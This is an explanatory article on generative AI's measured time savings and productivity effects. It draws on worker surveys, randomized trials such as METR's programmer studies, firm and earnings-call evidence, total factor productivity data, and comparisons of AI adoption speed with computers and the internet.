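The brackets can make the estimate of time saved too high or too low. They are about an hour wide, which is a lot when the typical user probably saves only an hour or two a week. Counting everyone who saved "an hour or less" as half an hour instead of a full hour would lower the average by about 7 percent. The RPS also has no bracket for users who saved no time or lost time, though 13 percent of users in the Census survey said that AI had saved them nothing or slowed them down. The top bracket can make the estimate too low because it doesn't record how large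 the largest savings were.

#### Checking, correcting and other people's time

In principle, the question already accounts for the time people spend writing requests and fixing the results, because that time is part of the hours they worked and only the *additional* hours count as saved. But people may remember that a chatbot drafted a report in ten seconds and forget the 40 minutes they spent correcting it.

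*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, examined why part of that use produced nothing valuable. In response, 21 percent of respondents described the work of prompting and steering the agent, and 18 percent described the work of verifying its output. For some of them, prompting and checking could take more time than the agent saved.

The engineers' estimates of hours saved covered only their own tools, not the time they spent on material that colleagues had produced with AI. The RPS question also omits this time. If the marketing manager at the invented building-supply firm saves an hour by having AI write a long proposal, and six colleagues each need ten extra minutes to read it, the manager will report an hour saved even though the firm has saved no time.

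AI can also create work for people who don't use it. Humlum told Fortune (2025) that he had to change exams so that students couldn't use AI to cheat. If a teacher spends three hours a week on such changes and never uses a chatbot, the RPS counts zero hours saved rather than three hours lost.

#### Work that nobody would have done by hand

AI makes some tasks so easy that people do them for the first time. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems and studies their effect on programmers, tried to measure how much this inflates estimates of time saved. In early 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders (METR, 2026). Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, their median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

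METR gives an example of someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The rest of the week goes at the usual speed. The person's average speed is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times the normal speed

If someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would otherwise have taken 120 hours, the literal answer to the RPS question would be 116 additional hours. But the person would never have built the website without AI, and it may not be worth much. The survey's low top bracket stops one such answer from distorting the average.

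Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about past errors of this kind, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

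#### Benefits other than time

Workers can benefit from AI without saving time. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025) points out that some people may use it to do better work in the same hours, which the RPS question would not capture. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers with access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, 86 percent were satisfied with it, although around 60 percent saved less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although it saved them only 30 minutes a week.

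### Trials that timed the work

Randomized trials measure time savings instead of relying on guesses. Researchers randomly decide who may use AI, or for which tasks, and compare how long the work takes.

Early trials found large time savings. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals. ChatGPT cut the time by 40 percent and raised the quality of the writing by 18 percent. At that speed, a person can do two thirds more work in an hour, a bigger gain than RPS users report. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists smaller gains from studies in real workplaces: 14 to 15 percent for customer-support agents and 26 percent for software developers.

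In another early trial, freelance programmers underestimated how much AI helped them. They finished a standard task 56 percent faster with Copilot but thought it had made them only about 35 percent more productive, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with sixteen experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for a long time. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20 percent.

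That is an error of nearly 40 percentage points. RPS users' answers imply that AI cuts the time for a task by about 29 percent. If they overestimated by as much as METR's programmers did, AI would be slowing them down, and there would be no national savings.

METR's programmers knew their projects extremely well, so they worked fast without AI and had to correct AI-generated code that didn't fit. The freelancers in the Copilot trial had a small, self-contained task in a project that none of them knew. Most office work is probably somewhere between the two, so neither result is likely to be typical. The METR trial does show that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI helped them, even after they finish a task.

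#### The same experiment with newer tools

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 percent for ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4 percent for the new recruits. The confidence intervals were wide, from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase for the returning programmers and from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase for the new recruits.

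METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse to take part.

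The experiment left out the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the true savings were probably larger. In a separate progress report, METR (2026) goes further and says the data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The direction is believable, but an experiment with these gaps can't establish the size of the effect.

Agents made the timing unreliable because some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long either task had taken. RPS respondents who work this way face the same difficulty.

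#### Small tasks

Two sets of experiments published in 2026 tested people on the kind of small task that makes up much everyday chatbot use. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding two numbers or editing a sentence. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Other people then did them, some with a chatbot and some alone.

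| | Without AI (seconds) | With AI (seconds) | Saved (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

People accurately predicted how long they would take working alone, but they expected working with AI to take half as long as it did. On the easier tasks, people who used AI were 10 seconds slower than people who worked alone, mostly because writing or pasting in the request took time.

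Practice didn't correct the mistake. Yu and colleagues had some participants do their first two tasks with AI and others do theirs alone. Those who began with AI chose it for 44.5 percent of the easy tasks that followed, while those who began alone chose it for 27.7 percent. The group that began with AI was also less likely to recognize that working alone was faster.

A related experiment by the same team suggests this may be because people mistake an easier task for a quicker one. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave participants GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. AI clearly saved time on only three of 24 tasks, including summarizing a long article, but people found the work easier overall. On a logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but using it took them nearly two minutes longer because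 the answers were long and hard to follow.

But the case study of engineers doesn't support this explanation. Their ratings of mental effort were barely correlated with the hours they said they had saved (0.11). About half found that agents made their work less mentally tiring, while 31 percent found that agents made it more tiring.

A better model wouldn't have changed the results for small tasks much, because GPT-4o took only about three seconds to respond. People spent the rest of the time writing requests and reading answers. AI built into the program where they already work could shorten both steps. The findings don't apply to larger jobs, where a minute of typing is a small part of the total time. Even in the GPT-4o experiment, AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks.

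#### Trials at work

Recent trials in real jobs have produced mixed results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An AI assistant shortened chats and raised customer ratings. But the best employees, who handle several chats at once, spent more time away from each conversation and replied more slowly with the assistant. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a January 2026 trial by the AI company Anthropic in which junior engineers finished only marginally faster with AI and scored much lower on a quiz about the work.

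The results also depend on how researchers measure the effect. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found the most positive results in studies that relied on developers' own perceptions, and many more neutral and negative results in studies that used objective measures.

One way to correct the national figure is to replace workers' estimates with the 27 percent average from the early trials that Bick and colleagues cite:

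5.3% × 0.27 = 1.4 percent of all hours

That estimate is a third less than the 2.1 percent that workers reported in August 2026. It may be too low because the trials tested chatbots and coding assistants that are several years old, or too high because researchers tend to choose tasks that suit AI. Trials of current agents would help settle this, but the people who save the most time with agents are now the least willing to work without them, as some participants would have to.

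## Whether saved time becomes output

If workers had used all the time AI saved them to produce more, US output per hour in August 2026 would have been about 1.6 percent higher than without generative AI. Surveys of workers and firms suggest the real gain is much smaller. Official productivity statistics can't yet show how much smaller, because they normally fluctuate by as much as the effect.

### From saved hours to a percentage of output

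The 1.6 percent comes from a method that Bick and colleagues built on a textbook model of production:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

Here *Y* is the economy's output, *K* is its capital (machines, buildings and software), *L* is labor, and *A* is how efficiently the economy combines capital and labor. The exponent α is capital's share of production costs, so 1 − α is labor's share. Labor is measured in hours weighted by wages, so an hour from someone who earns twice the average wage counts double.

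If people use their saved hours to do more of the same work, *L* grows as if they had worked that many extra hours, while capital, efficiency and actual hours worked stay the same. A 1 percent rise in *L* then raises output by 1 percent times labor's share.

Suppose that at the invented building-supply firm the owner earns $50 an hour, the marketing manager $35, the bookkeeper $28, the salesperson $25 and the other six $20 each. At those wages, the 8.5 saved hours are worth about $316, and the firm's 400 hours cost $10,320. Effective labor therefore rises by 3.1 percent, although AI saved only 2.1 percent of the hours, because the people who save the most time are also the best paid. With a labor share of 0.57, output rises by 1.7 percent.

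The national estimate for November 2024 was a 1.1 percent rise in output, calculated from a 1.9 percent rise in effective labor and assuming that capital stays fixed. If firms added equipment in proportion to effective labor, output would eventually rise by the full 1.9 percent.

Daron Acemoglu had earlier estimated a gain of 0.7 percent using nearly the same arithmetic, but he started from predictions of which tasks AI could do. The last column of the table is the product of the first three.

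| Estimate | Share of work done with AI, weighted by wages (%) | Gain while using AI (%) | Labor share | Output gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6 | 27 | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| Bick and colleagues, late 2024 | 5.7 | 33 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| The same, with the gain from trials | 5.7 | 27 | 0.57 | 0.9 |

Acemoglu expected the gain to build up over ten years. Workers reported that by late 2024 they were already using AI for more of their work than he had assumed for the whole decade. His estimate of the gain may still be right, since he could have underestimated how much workers would use AI and overestimated how much that use would achieve.

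In November 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming returned to the question in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, looking for effects of AI in the wider economy. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, they pooled survey waves from early 2025 and found time savings of 1.6 percent of work hours, which implied a 1.3 percent boost to labor productivity since ChatGPT's release. The same ratio of productivity gain to time saved would put the potential gain for August 2026 at about 1.7 percent, close to the 1.6 percent that the 2024 ratio gives.

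All of these figures depend on the assumption that no saved time is wasted. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out the same assumption in some of the data. The model also depends on a less obvious assumption, that an hour of one person's work can always replace an hour of someone else's, after adjusting for pay. An extra hour of marketing does little for a firm that is short of drivers, for example, and Bick and colleagues acknowledge that the gain would be smaller if hours can't be swapped in this way.

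### What workers do with the time

The most direct evidence on how people use saved time comes from South Korea. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* is unusual because it asked 5,512 workers about time and output separately. In May and June 2025, respondents chose their main tasks from a list and reported how generative AI had changed the hours each one took. They also rated their current output against a pre-AI level of 100, so an answer of 120 meant they got 20 percent more done.

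People who had used AI in the previous week spent an average of 3.8 percent less time working, which comes to 1.4 percent across all workers. About half of the users saw almost no change. Some saved more than 20 percent of their time, and a few needed more time than before. About 70 percent of the typical user's saved time came from a single task.

If people put saved time into extra work, those who saved the most time should also have increased their output the most. The correlation between the two was 0.008, or practically zero. After adjusting for occupation, industry and personal characteristics, the researchers estimated that each 1 percent of time saved went with 0.000 percent more output, with a standard error of 0.162 and a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.3 to +0.3. If all saved time became output, the estimate would be about 1. The interval excludes that, but it is consistent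 with up to a third of the saved time having become output. If a third were also the limit in the United States, the potential gain of 1.6 percent would shrink to about half a percent.

That limit is probably too strict. Both answers are guesses, and random errors in guesses make a correlation look weaker than it is. Also, 36 percent of users said that their output had fallen since they began using AI, and two fifths of those said it was because they weren't used to the tools. It's hard to believe that so many people keep using something that makes them produce less. Some may have left out what the AI produced.

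The study concludes that workers mainly take the gain as on-the-job leisure, meaning breaks and idle time during the working day. Among users, leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. If people actively work for 36 of those hours, a saving of 3.8 percent is nearly an hour and a half, so leisure accounts for a little more than a third of it. Some of the rest may have gone into shorter days or into tasks that respondents didn't list.

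The answers about job satisfaction fit the idea that workers keep part of the gain. Among people whose output changed by the same amount, those who saved 10 percent more of their time reported a 0.4-point larger improvement in satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to +5. This makes sense for someone with a fixed salary and workload, who gains nothing by finishing early and asking for more work. The Korean researchers expect larger output gains only if employers redesign jobs and reward people for producing more.

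American workers report limited changes in how they spend their time. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. The finding on effort is some evidence against the leisure explanation, since people who had slowed down would presumably find their work less demanding. It is more consistent with AI speeding up a few steps and leaving the rest of the job unchanged. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* also finds that the benefits are mostly in individual tasks rather than in how the workplace as a whole operates. Employees report larger gains when they use AI in more ways, when it fits their existing systems and when their managers actively support it.

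Workers could also use saved time to go home early, which would raise productivity if their employers recorded the shorter hours. The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard can test this because it linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. AI users reported saving time, but the study found no significant effect on recorded hours or earnings in any occupation. The estimates in the first version of the paper, published in 2025, ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

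In Denmark, the saved time did not shorten AI users' recorded working weeks, and employers did not pay them noticeably more. The study didn't measure output, and pay can take years to reflect it, so these workers may still have produced more. The data end in 2024, before most people had access to AI agents.

### Work that waits for the next step

Some people put their saved time into more work, but their firm's output may not rise much if a colleague has to check, approve or sell what they produce. The clearest evidence comes from programmers because software projects record each step.

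Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes the research in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a release takes ten weeks, with four for writing code and six for planning, review and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the four weeks become about 1.4, and the release takes 7.4 weeks. The team can then publish 35 percent more releases a year, close to what the researchers found. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could publish only 67 percent more. Slow reviews may not be the only reason, since some of the additional code may have gone into larger releases or experiments that nobody meant to publish.

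*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied one company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The 802 developers doubled their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to a project. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by submitting work that soon failed. But they could have met it partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces. A count of code changes also doesn't show whether customers got a better product.

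The same thing happens outside software. In an interview for *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the St. Louis Fed economist Serdar Ozkan and a colleague discussed why AI hasn't visibly raised productivity. One reason is that however fast AI makes drafting or analysis, two people still have to schedule a meeting and attend it. At the building-supply firm, the marketing manager could use five saved hours for a campaign that brings in 20 more orders a week. If the drivers are already fully booked, those orders wait, and the firm sells no more than before.

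Firms can remove some of these obstacles by hiring more drivers or testers, or by using AI for reviews as well. The 30 percent rise in releases is therefore a better guide to the effect of AI coding tools in their first years than to their eventual effect. But each change takes time and money, and a firm will make it only if it can sell the additional output.

### Output that is worth less

Ozkan suggests that a real gain could also vanish from the productivity figures when AI makes something much cheaper to produce and its price falls. Anyone can now generate marketing material or a simple animation in moments, so nobody can charge what these used to cost. On this account, the loss in value cancels out the gain in quantity.

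A design studio that makes twice as many logos at half the price has the same revenue per employee as before. Official productivity figures, however, adjust output for price changes. If statisticians record that logos now cost half as much, they count the same revenue as twice the output. The gain disappears from the figures only if they miss the fall in price, which is likely for custom services that have no standard price to track.

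Additional output can also be of little use to anyone. If every building-supply firm in town uses AI to run twice as many advertisements, builders will still need the same amount of timber. Each marketing manager really has saved time and produced more, but together the firms sell no more than before. Better price statistics wouldn't reveal a productivity gain in this case because there isn't one.

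### What firms report

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69 percent of firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity or employment.

These answers weaken the survey estimates less than they seem to. The question defined productivity as sales per employee, which constantly changes with prices, demand and staff turnover. An executive would hardly notice if AI had raised it by 1 percent over three years, and could reasonably answer "no effect". The average could also be positive if a few firms gained a lot. If AI had raised productivity by 10 percent at one firm in ten and had no effect at the rest, the average gain would be 1 percent. The answers do rule out a large gain at most firms.

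The same executives expect more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Change (%) |
|---|---|
| Productivity, all four countries | +1.4 |
| Productivity, United States | +2.25 |
| Output, all four countries | +0.8 |
| Employment, all four countries | −0.7 |

About half of the productivity gain executives expect comes from employing fewer people and half from producing more. If they are right, some saved time will become output per hour through lower employment, even if the remaining workers do no more than they do now. Employees in the United States instead expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. The average forecast productivity gain, spread over three years, is less than half a percentage point a year overall and three quarters of a point in the United States.

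In public, companies also describe the gains mostly as still to come. Lichtenberg describes how Ozkan and two colleagues at the St. Louis Fed used an AI model to search about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which company leaders discuss results with investors. The calls came from 5,198 listed US firms between 2000 and 2025. By the end of 2025, about 15 percent of all comments on productivity were about AI. Roughly 95 percent of those comments described gains the speakers expected rather than gains already made.

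Executives have good reason to tell investors about successes, so their silence about past gains is fairly strong evidence that few firms have large ones to report. The 95 percent share has also held steady since 2023. If the gains promised in 2023 had arrived by 2025, more executives should have been describing them as already achieved.

Aakash Kalyani, another of the researchers, gives more weight to firms' actions than to their statements. Firms that speak well of AI have increased their investment and research spending, a link the team did not find when it first looked in 2024. But Lichtenberg cites a San Francisco Fed study that found this growth mainly among the largest technology companies, which are building AI infrastructure. Their spending shows that they expect to sell a lot of AI, but it is weak evidence of whether the firms that buy it will produce more.

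Profits show a similar pattern. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit. That share had not grown, even as more of their workers used AI. Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, however, since a firm that passes its savings on to customers may become more productive without earning more.

### The case that AI already shows in the statistics

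US labor productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT's release than before the pandemic. According to SmartBrief, productivity in the nonfarm business sector, which covers most of the private economy, rose by 2.16 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025. It rose by 1.43 percent a year from 2015 to 2019. Over two and a half years, the difference adds up to about 1.9 percentage points. The 1.3 percent potential gain that Bick and colleagues calculated for early 2025 would account for about two thirds of that.

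A match between two national totals is weak evidence, because so much else changed after the pandemic. Comparing industries is more informative, because if AI caused productivity growth to speed up, it should have sped up most in the industries that use AI most.

In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues compared each US industry's growth in output per worker with its own trend from 2015 to 2019. From the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster relative to their trend. The correlation between AI use and growth relative to trend was 0.46.

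The economists found something similar in 29 European countries, where they could adjust for differences between countries and between industries. Productivity grew 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points a year faster from 2022 to 2024 where the share of firms that had adopted AI by 2025 was 10 percentage points higher. They found no clear relationship when they ran the same comparison for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI was available. That counts against the simplest objection, that AI spread fastest in industries where productivity was already growing faster.

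The main reason to doubt the US industry estimates is that the effects are too large for the amount of time workers report saving. In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers and 32 percent of European workers used AI for their jobs. By the US industry estimates, that 11-point difference in adoption would have raised American productivity by about 3.2 percent relative to Europe since 2022. But American workers reported saving 2.3 percent of their hours, compared with 1.4 percent in Europe. Even if every saved hour became output, the difference of 0.9 percentage points would explain less than a third of the 3.2 percent.

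Workers might be underestimating their savings, or AI might have benefits other than saving time, such as better products. But factors other than AI seem more likely to explain most of the pattern. Industries with many AI users also tend to have well-educated staff and modern software, and fast-growing firms may find it easier to pay for AI. Bick and colleagues say they have not established cause and effect.

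### The case that it does not

Labor productivity can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Economists therefore also look at total factor productivity (*A* in the production model), the growth in output that increases in labor and capital do not explain. Official statistics count the hours people actually work, so if workers turned saved time into output, the gain would also appear in total factor productivity.

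So far there has been no sign that saved time becomes output. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* reports that total factor productivity has grown by an average of 1.11 percent a year since ChatGPT's release, slightly below its historical average of 1.23 percent. These figures adjust for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. In the four quarters to the end of 2025, growth was only 0.32 percent.

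Total factor productivity growth in 2025 raises doubts about the optimistic view. Bick and colleagues estimate that time savings rose from 1.6 to 2.0 percent of work hours between the first and last quarters of the year. By their method, this should have added about 0.3 percentage points to productivity, roughly as much as total factor productivity grew in the whole year. Either AI accounted for nearly all of that growth and the rest of the economy barely became more efficient, or much of the saved time never became output. One year of data is too little to tell which, especially since total factor productivity is what remains after subtracting several other estimates, so errors in any of them affect it.

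Using industry data up to the middle of 2025, the Kansas City Fed found in February 2026 that labor productivity had risen further above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, and that industries with more AI use had grown faster. But a small set of industries accounted for most of the national gain, and AI adoption did little to explain which industries those were. An industry can use a lot of AI and grow much faster without adding much to the national total if it is small or if its contribution was already large.

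The choice of dates also makes recent growth look stronger. The recent trend line in the Kansas City Fed's chart begins in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. US productivity had fallen earlier that year, so some of the growth since then is probably recovery. The recent growth rate of 2.16 percent a year is faster than in the late 2010s, the comparison period, but close to the average since the 1940s.

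### Why a small gain is hard to see

Even if workers turned all of their saved time into output, the gain might not be visible in the statistics for a long time. A gain of 1.6 percent between ChatGPT's release and August 2026 is about 0.4 percentage points a year. Lichtenberg reports that labor productivity grew by 1.6 percent in 2023 and 2.3 percent in 2024, a difference of 0.7 points, which is larger than AI's entire annual contribution would have been.

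Statisticians would need to average over many years for these swings to cancel out. Suppose that growth in a typical year is one percentage point above or below its long-run average, and that each year is independent of the one before. After *n* years, the typical error in the average is 1 ÷ √*n* points. For a gain of *g* points a year to be twice as large as that error, which is the usual standard for ruling out chance, the number of years has to be at least

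(2 ÷ *g*)²

That is 25 years with a gain of 0.4 points a year, but only four with a gain of one point. The calculation is generous because it assumes everyone agrees on how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

The FRED Blog suggests that generative AI could show up in the productivity statistics if the trend in time savings continues. At the recent pace, that would take a long time. Savings rose from 1.6 percent of work hours in early 2025 to 2.2 percent in the spring of 2026, roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. By the economists' method, that amounts to a productivity gain of about 0.3 percentage points a year, even if workers lose none of the saved time to leisure or to waiting for the next step. For AI to stand out in the national figures within a few years, time savings would have to grow about three times as fast, or AI would have to raise output in ways that workers don't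 count as time saved.

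## How fast AI has spread compared with computers and the internet

One reason to expect time savings to grow faster is that people adopted AI sooner after its launch than they adopted earlier technologies. By the most common comparison, generative AI reached about 44 percent of American workers in a third of the time computers took. AI did spread faster, but how much faster depends heavily on the start dates used. These comparisons count users, and nobody knows whether hours of use have also grown faster.

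### The same question, forty years apart

In October 1984, the Census Bureau added questions about computers to the Current Population Survey. It asked employed people, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" The bureau repeated the question in 1989, 1993, 1997, 2001 and 2003, and dropped the word "directly" in the last two surveys. Bick and colleagues copied the later wording when they wrote "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", so that they could compare the answers. They also asked about AI use "outside your job", rather than "at home" as in the old survey, because people also use AI on their phones.

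The data on internet use are less detailed. From 2001 to 2009 the bureau asked whether people used the internet "at any location", which doesn't separate work from private use. For other years the economists rely on the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that estimates internet use from the subscriber records of regulators and service providers. Its figures cover people of all ages, while the surveys cover adults aged 18 to 64, but the two internet series agree closely where they overlap.

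Bick and colleagues compare technologies that began decades apart by counting the years since each one's first mass-market product. They chose the starting dates partly by asking ChatGPT. For computers, the count starts with the IBM PC in August 1981, the first computer to sell more than a million units. For the internet, it starts in April 1995, when the National Science Foundation shut down its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic. For generative AI, it starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

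### The three curves

The table shows the share of people who used each technology. The AI figures include the correction for users whom the early surveys missed.

| Technology | Date | Years since first mass-market product | Used it for any purpose (%) | Workers who used it for their job (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | October 1984 | 3.2 | 20 | 25 |
| Computer | 1993 | 12 | about 40 | – |
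| Computer | 2001 | 20 | 66 | – |
| Computer | 2003 | 22 | 70 | – |
| Internet | 1997 | 2 | 20 | – |
| Internet | 2000 | 5 | about 40 | – |
| Internet | 2002 | 7 | 60 | – |
| Internet | 2015 | 20 | 75 | – |
| Internet | 2021 | 26 | about 90 | – |
| Generative AI | August 2024 | 1.7 | 44.6 | 33.3 |
| Generative AI | August 2025 | 2.7 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| Generative AI | February 2026 | 3.2 | – | 43.4 |
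| Generative AI | May 2026 | 3.5 | 62 | 45.2 |
| Generative AI | August 2026 | 3.7 | 60.8 | 40.5 |

Counting all uses, generative AI reached 60 percent of adults in about half the time the internet took. Computers needed well over 15 years to reach that share.

The share of workers using computers on the job was 25 percent in October 1984, and the share using generative AI was 43.4 percent in February 2026. These dates give the fairest comparison because both came a little over three years after launch.

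This gap is much larger than the one the economists first reported. In early 2025 they put AI use at work at 27 percent after two years and concluded that it had spread about as fast as the PC. Correcting for missed users raised that number. It also made the comparison fairer, because the 1984 survey had asked about use directly, while the early AI surveys had not. In the version they published in 2026, Bick and colleagues describe adoption at work as faster than the PC's. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* still used the older wording in July 2026, describing AI as spreading "as rapidly as" personal computers did in the 1980s.

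Harvard University's tracker now gives a higher figure for the difference in speed, "3x", because AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that computers did. That implies that computers took about 11 years and reached that share around 1992.

The tracker dates its "3x" claim to August 2026, but its figure for AI use at work that month is 40.5 percent. The claim fits the February and May figures, which average 44.3 percent. If computer use at work rose in a straight line from 25 percent in 1984 to 44 percent in 1992, it passed 40.5 percent after about 9.6 years. AI was at that level after 3.7 years, so by the August figure it spread about 2.6 times as fast. If the August figure is too low, as Gallup's polls suggest, "3x" is about right.

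### When to start counting

Three popular home computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, came out in 1977. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that counting from that year would make the spread of computers look slower. Each computer adoption figure would then fall four years later on the timeline, leaving AI further ahead.

The starting date for AI is just as debatable. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* considers starting with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, or with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The table below shows how much faster AI reached about 44 percent of workers than computers did, depending on the starting date chosen for each. It uses spring 2026 as the date when AI reached that share.

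| Starting point for AI | Years to reach about 44% of workers | Speed compared with computers since 1981 | Speed compared with computers since 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) | 3.5 | 3.1 times | 4.3 times |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 6 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |

AI spread faster in every case, but its lead ranges from slight to enormous. Epoch AI argues against going back very far, because language models before about 2020 were much worse and less useful. It also notes that Google may have been using transformers in its search engine, which had billions of users, before the current wave of generative AI. A survey about AI would have missed those users because they would not have known they were using the technology.

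The transformer also seems the wrong equivalent of the IBM PC because it was a research result, not a product an office worker could buy. If AI adoption is measured from a research result, computer adoption should be measured from the 1940s. GPT-3 is a closer equivalent, since companies could pay to build products on it, but few workers used it directly.

The 1984 question asked about computers in general, so a bank clerk who typed at a terminal connected to the bank's mainframe could answer yes without having used a PC. Some of the 25 percent were probably using such terminals, which had been in offices for years. If so, PCs spread more slowly than the curve suggests, and AI's lead over them is larger.

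### Lower costs and more use outside work

In 1984, someone had to buy an expensive machine to use a computer, and using the internet later meant paying for a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT has a free version that runs on devices people already own. One of the survey's economists told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that AI probably spread quickly because people already had computers and internet connections at home.

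An adoption rate is weaker evidence of usefulness for AI than it was for computers. An employer who spent thousands of dollars on a PC must have expected a substantial benefit, while a worker can try a free chatbot if the answer seems worth the minute it takes to type a question. Bick and colleagues also warn that similar adoption rates at work don't imply similar benefits.

Low costs also help explain why AI's early lead came almost entirely from private use. In the uncorrected figures for late 2024, 34 percent of adults used generative AI outside work, compared with 5 percent who used a computer at home in 1984. At work, 27 percent used AI, compared with 25 percent who used a computer in 1984. According to Quality Digest, private use of AI rose from 36.0 to 48.7 percent in the year to August 2025, while use at work rose by only about 4 points. AI's lead at work became clear later, mostly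 in the three survey waves from November 2025 to May 2026.

Private use may still matter for work if people bring their habits to the office. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, founder of the online storage company Box, who saw this happen in the early 2010s. Employees tired of their company's document software opened Box accounts on their own, and for the first few years their IT departments often weren't involved. AI could spread the same way, which would also explain why so many workers use it at firms that haven't officially adopted it.

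### Who adopted first

Early users of AI at work closely resemble early users of computers at work. The table uses figures from Bick and colleagues for computers in 1984 and AI in late 2024. The AI figures predate the correction, so they are somewhat low, but they still show the differences between groups.

| Workers | Used a computer for their job, 1984 (%) | Used generative AI for their job, 2024 (%) |
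|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 20.2 | 18.1 |
| Bachelor's degree | 42.5 | 36.2 |
| Graduate degree | 42.3 | 41.1 |
| Aged 18–29 | 24.8 | 28.7 |
| Aged 30–39 | 29.5 | 31.0 |
| Aged 40–49 | 24.6 | 30.5 |
| Aged 50–64 | 19.4 | 17.5 |
| Men | 21.6 | 29.1 |
| Women | 29.6 | 23.5 |

Both technologies were about twice as common among graduates as among other workers, and least common among people over 50. Use of both rose with pay up to roughly the 80th percentile of earnings, then fell. Among workers of similar age and education in similar jobs, users of either technology earned about 23 percent more a week than non-users. About two thirds of that difference came from higher hourly pay, and the rest from longer hours.

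Higher pay doesn't show that the technology made people more productive, because productive workers may take up new tools sooner, or the tools may suit the better-paid tasks within an occupation. For AI, the economists could also compare heavy and light users. People who used it every workday earned 40 percent more than comparable non-users, while users who hadn't used it in the past week earned no more than non-users.

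Only the gap between the sexes has reversed, with women ahead in computer use and men ahead in AI use. Women led in computer use because many of them were secretaries and administrative assistants, whose employers bought computers early. Workers in those jobs are now among the slower adopters of AI. A secretary in 1984 probably had little say in whether to use a word processor, but many people who use AI today decided to try it themselves.

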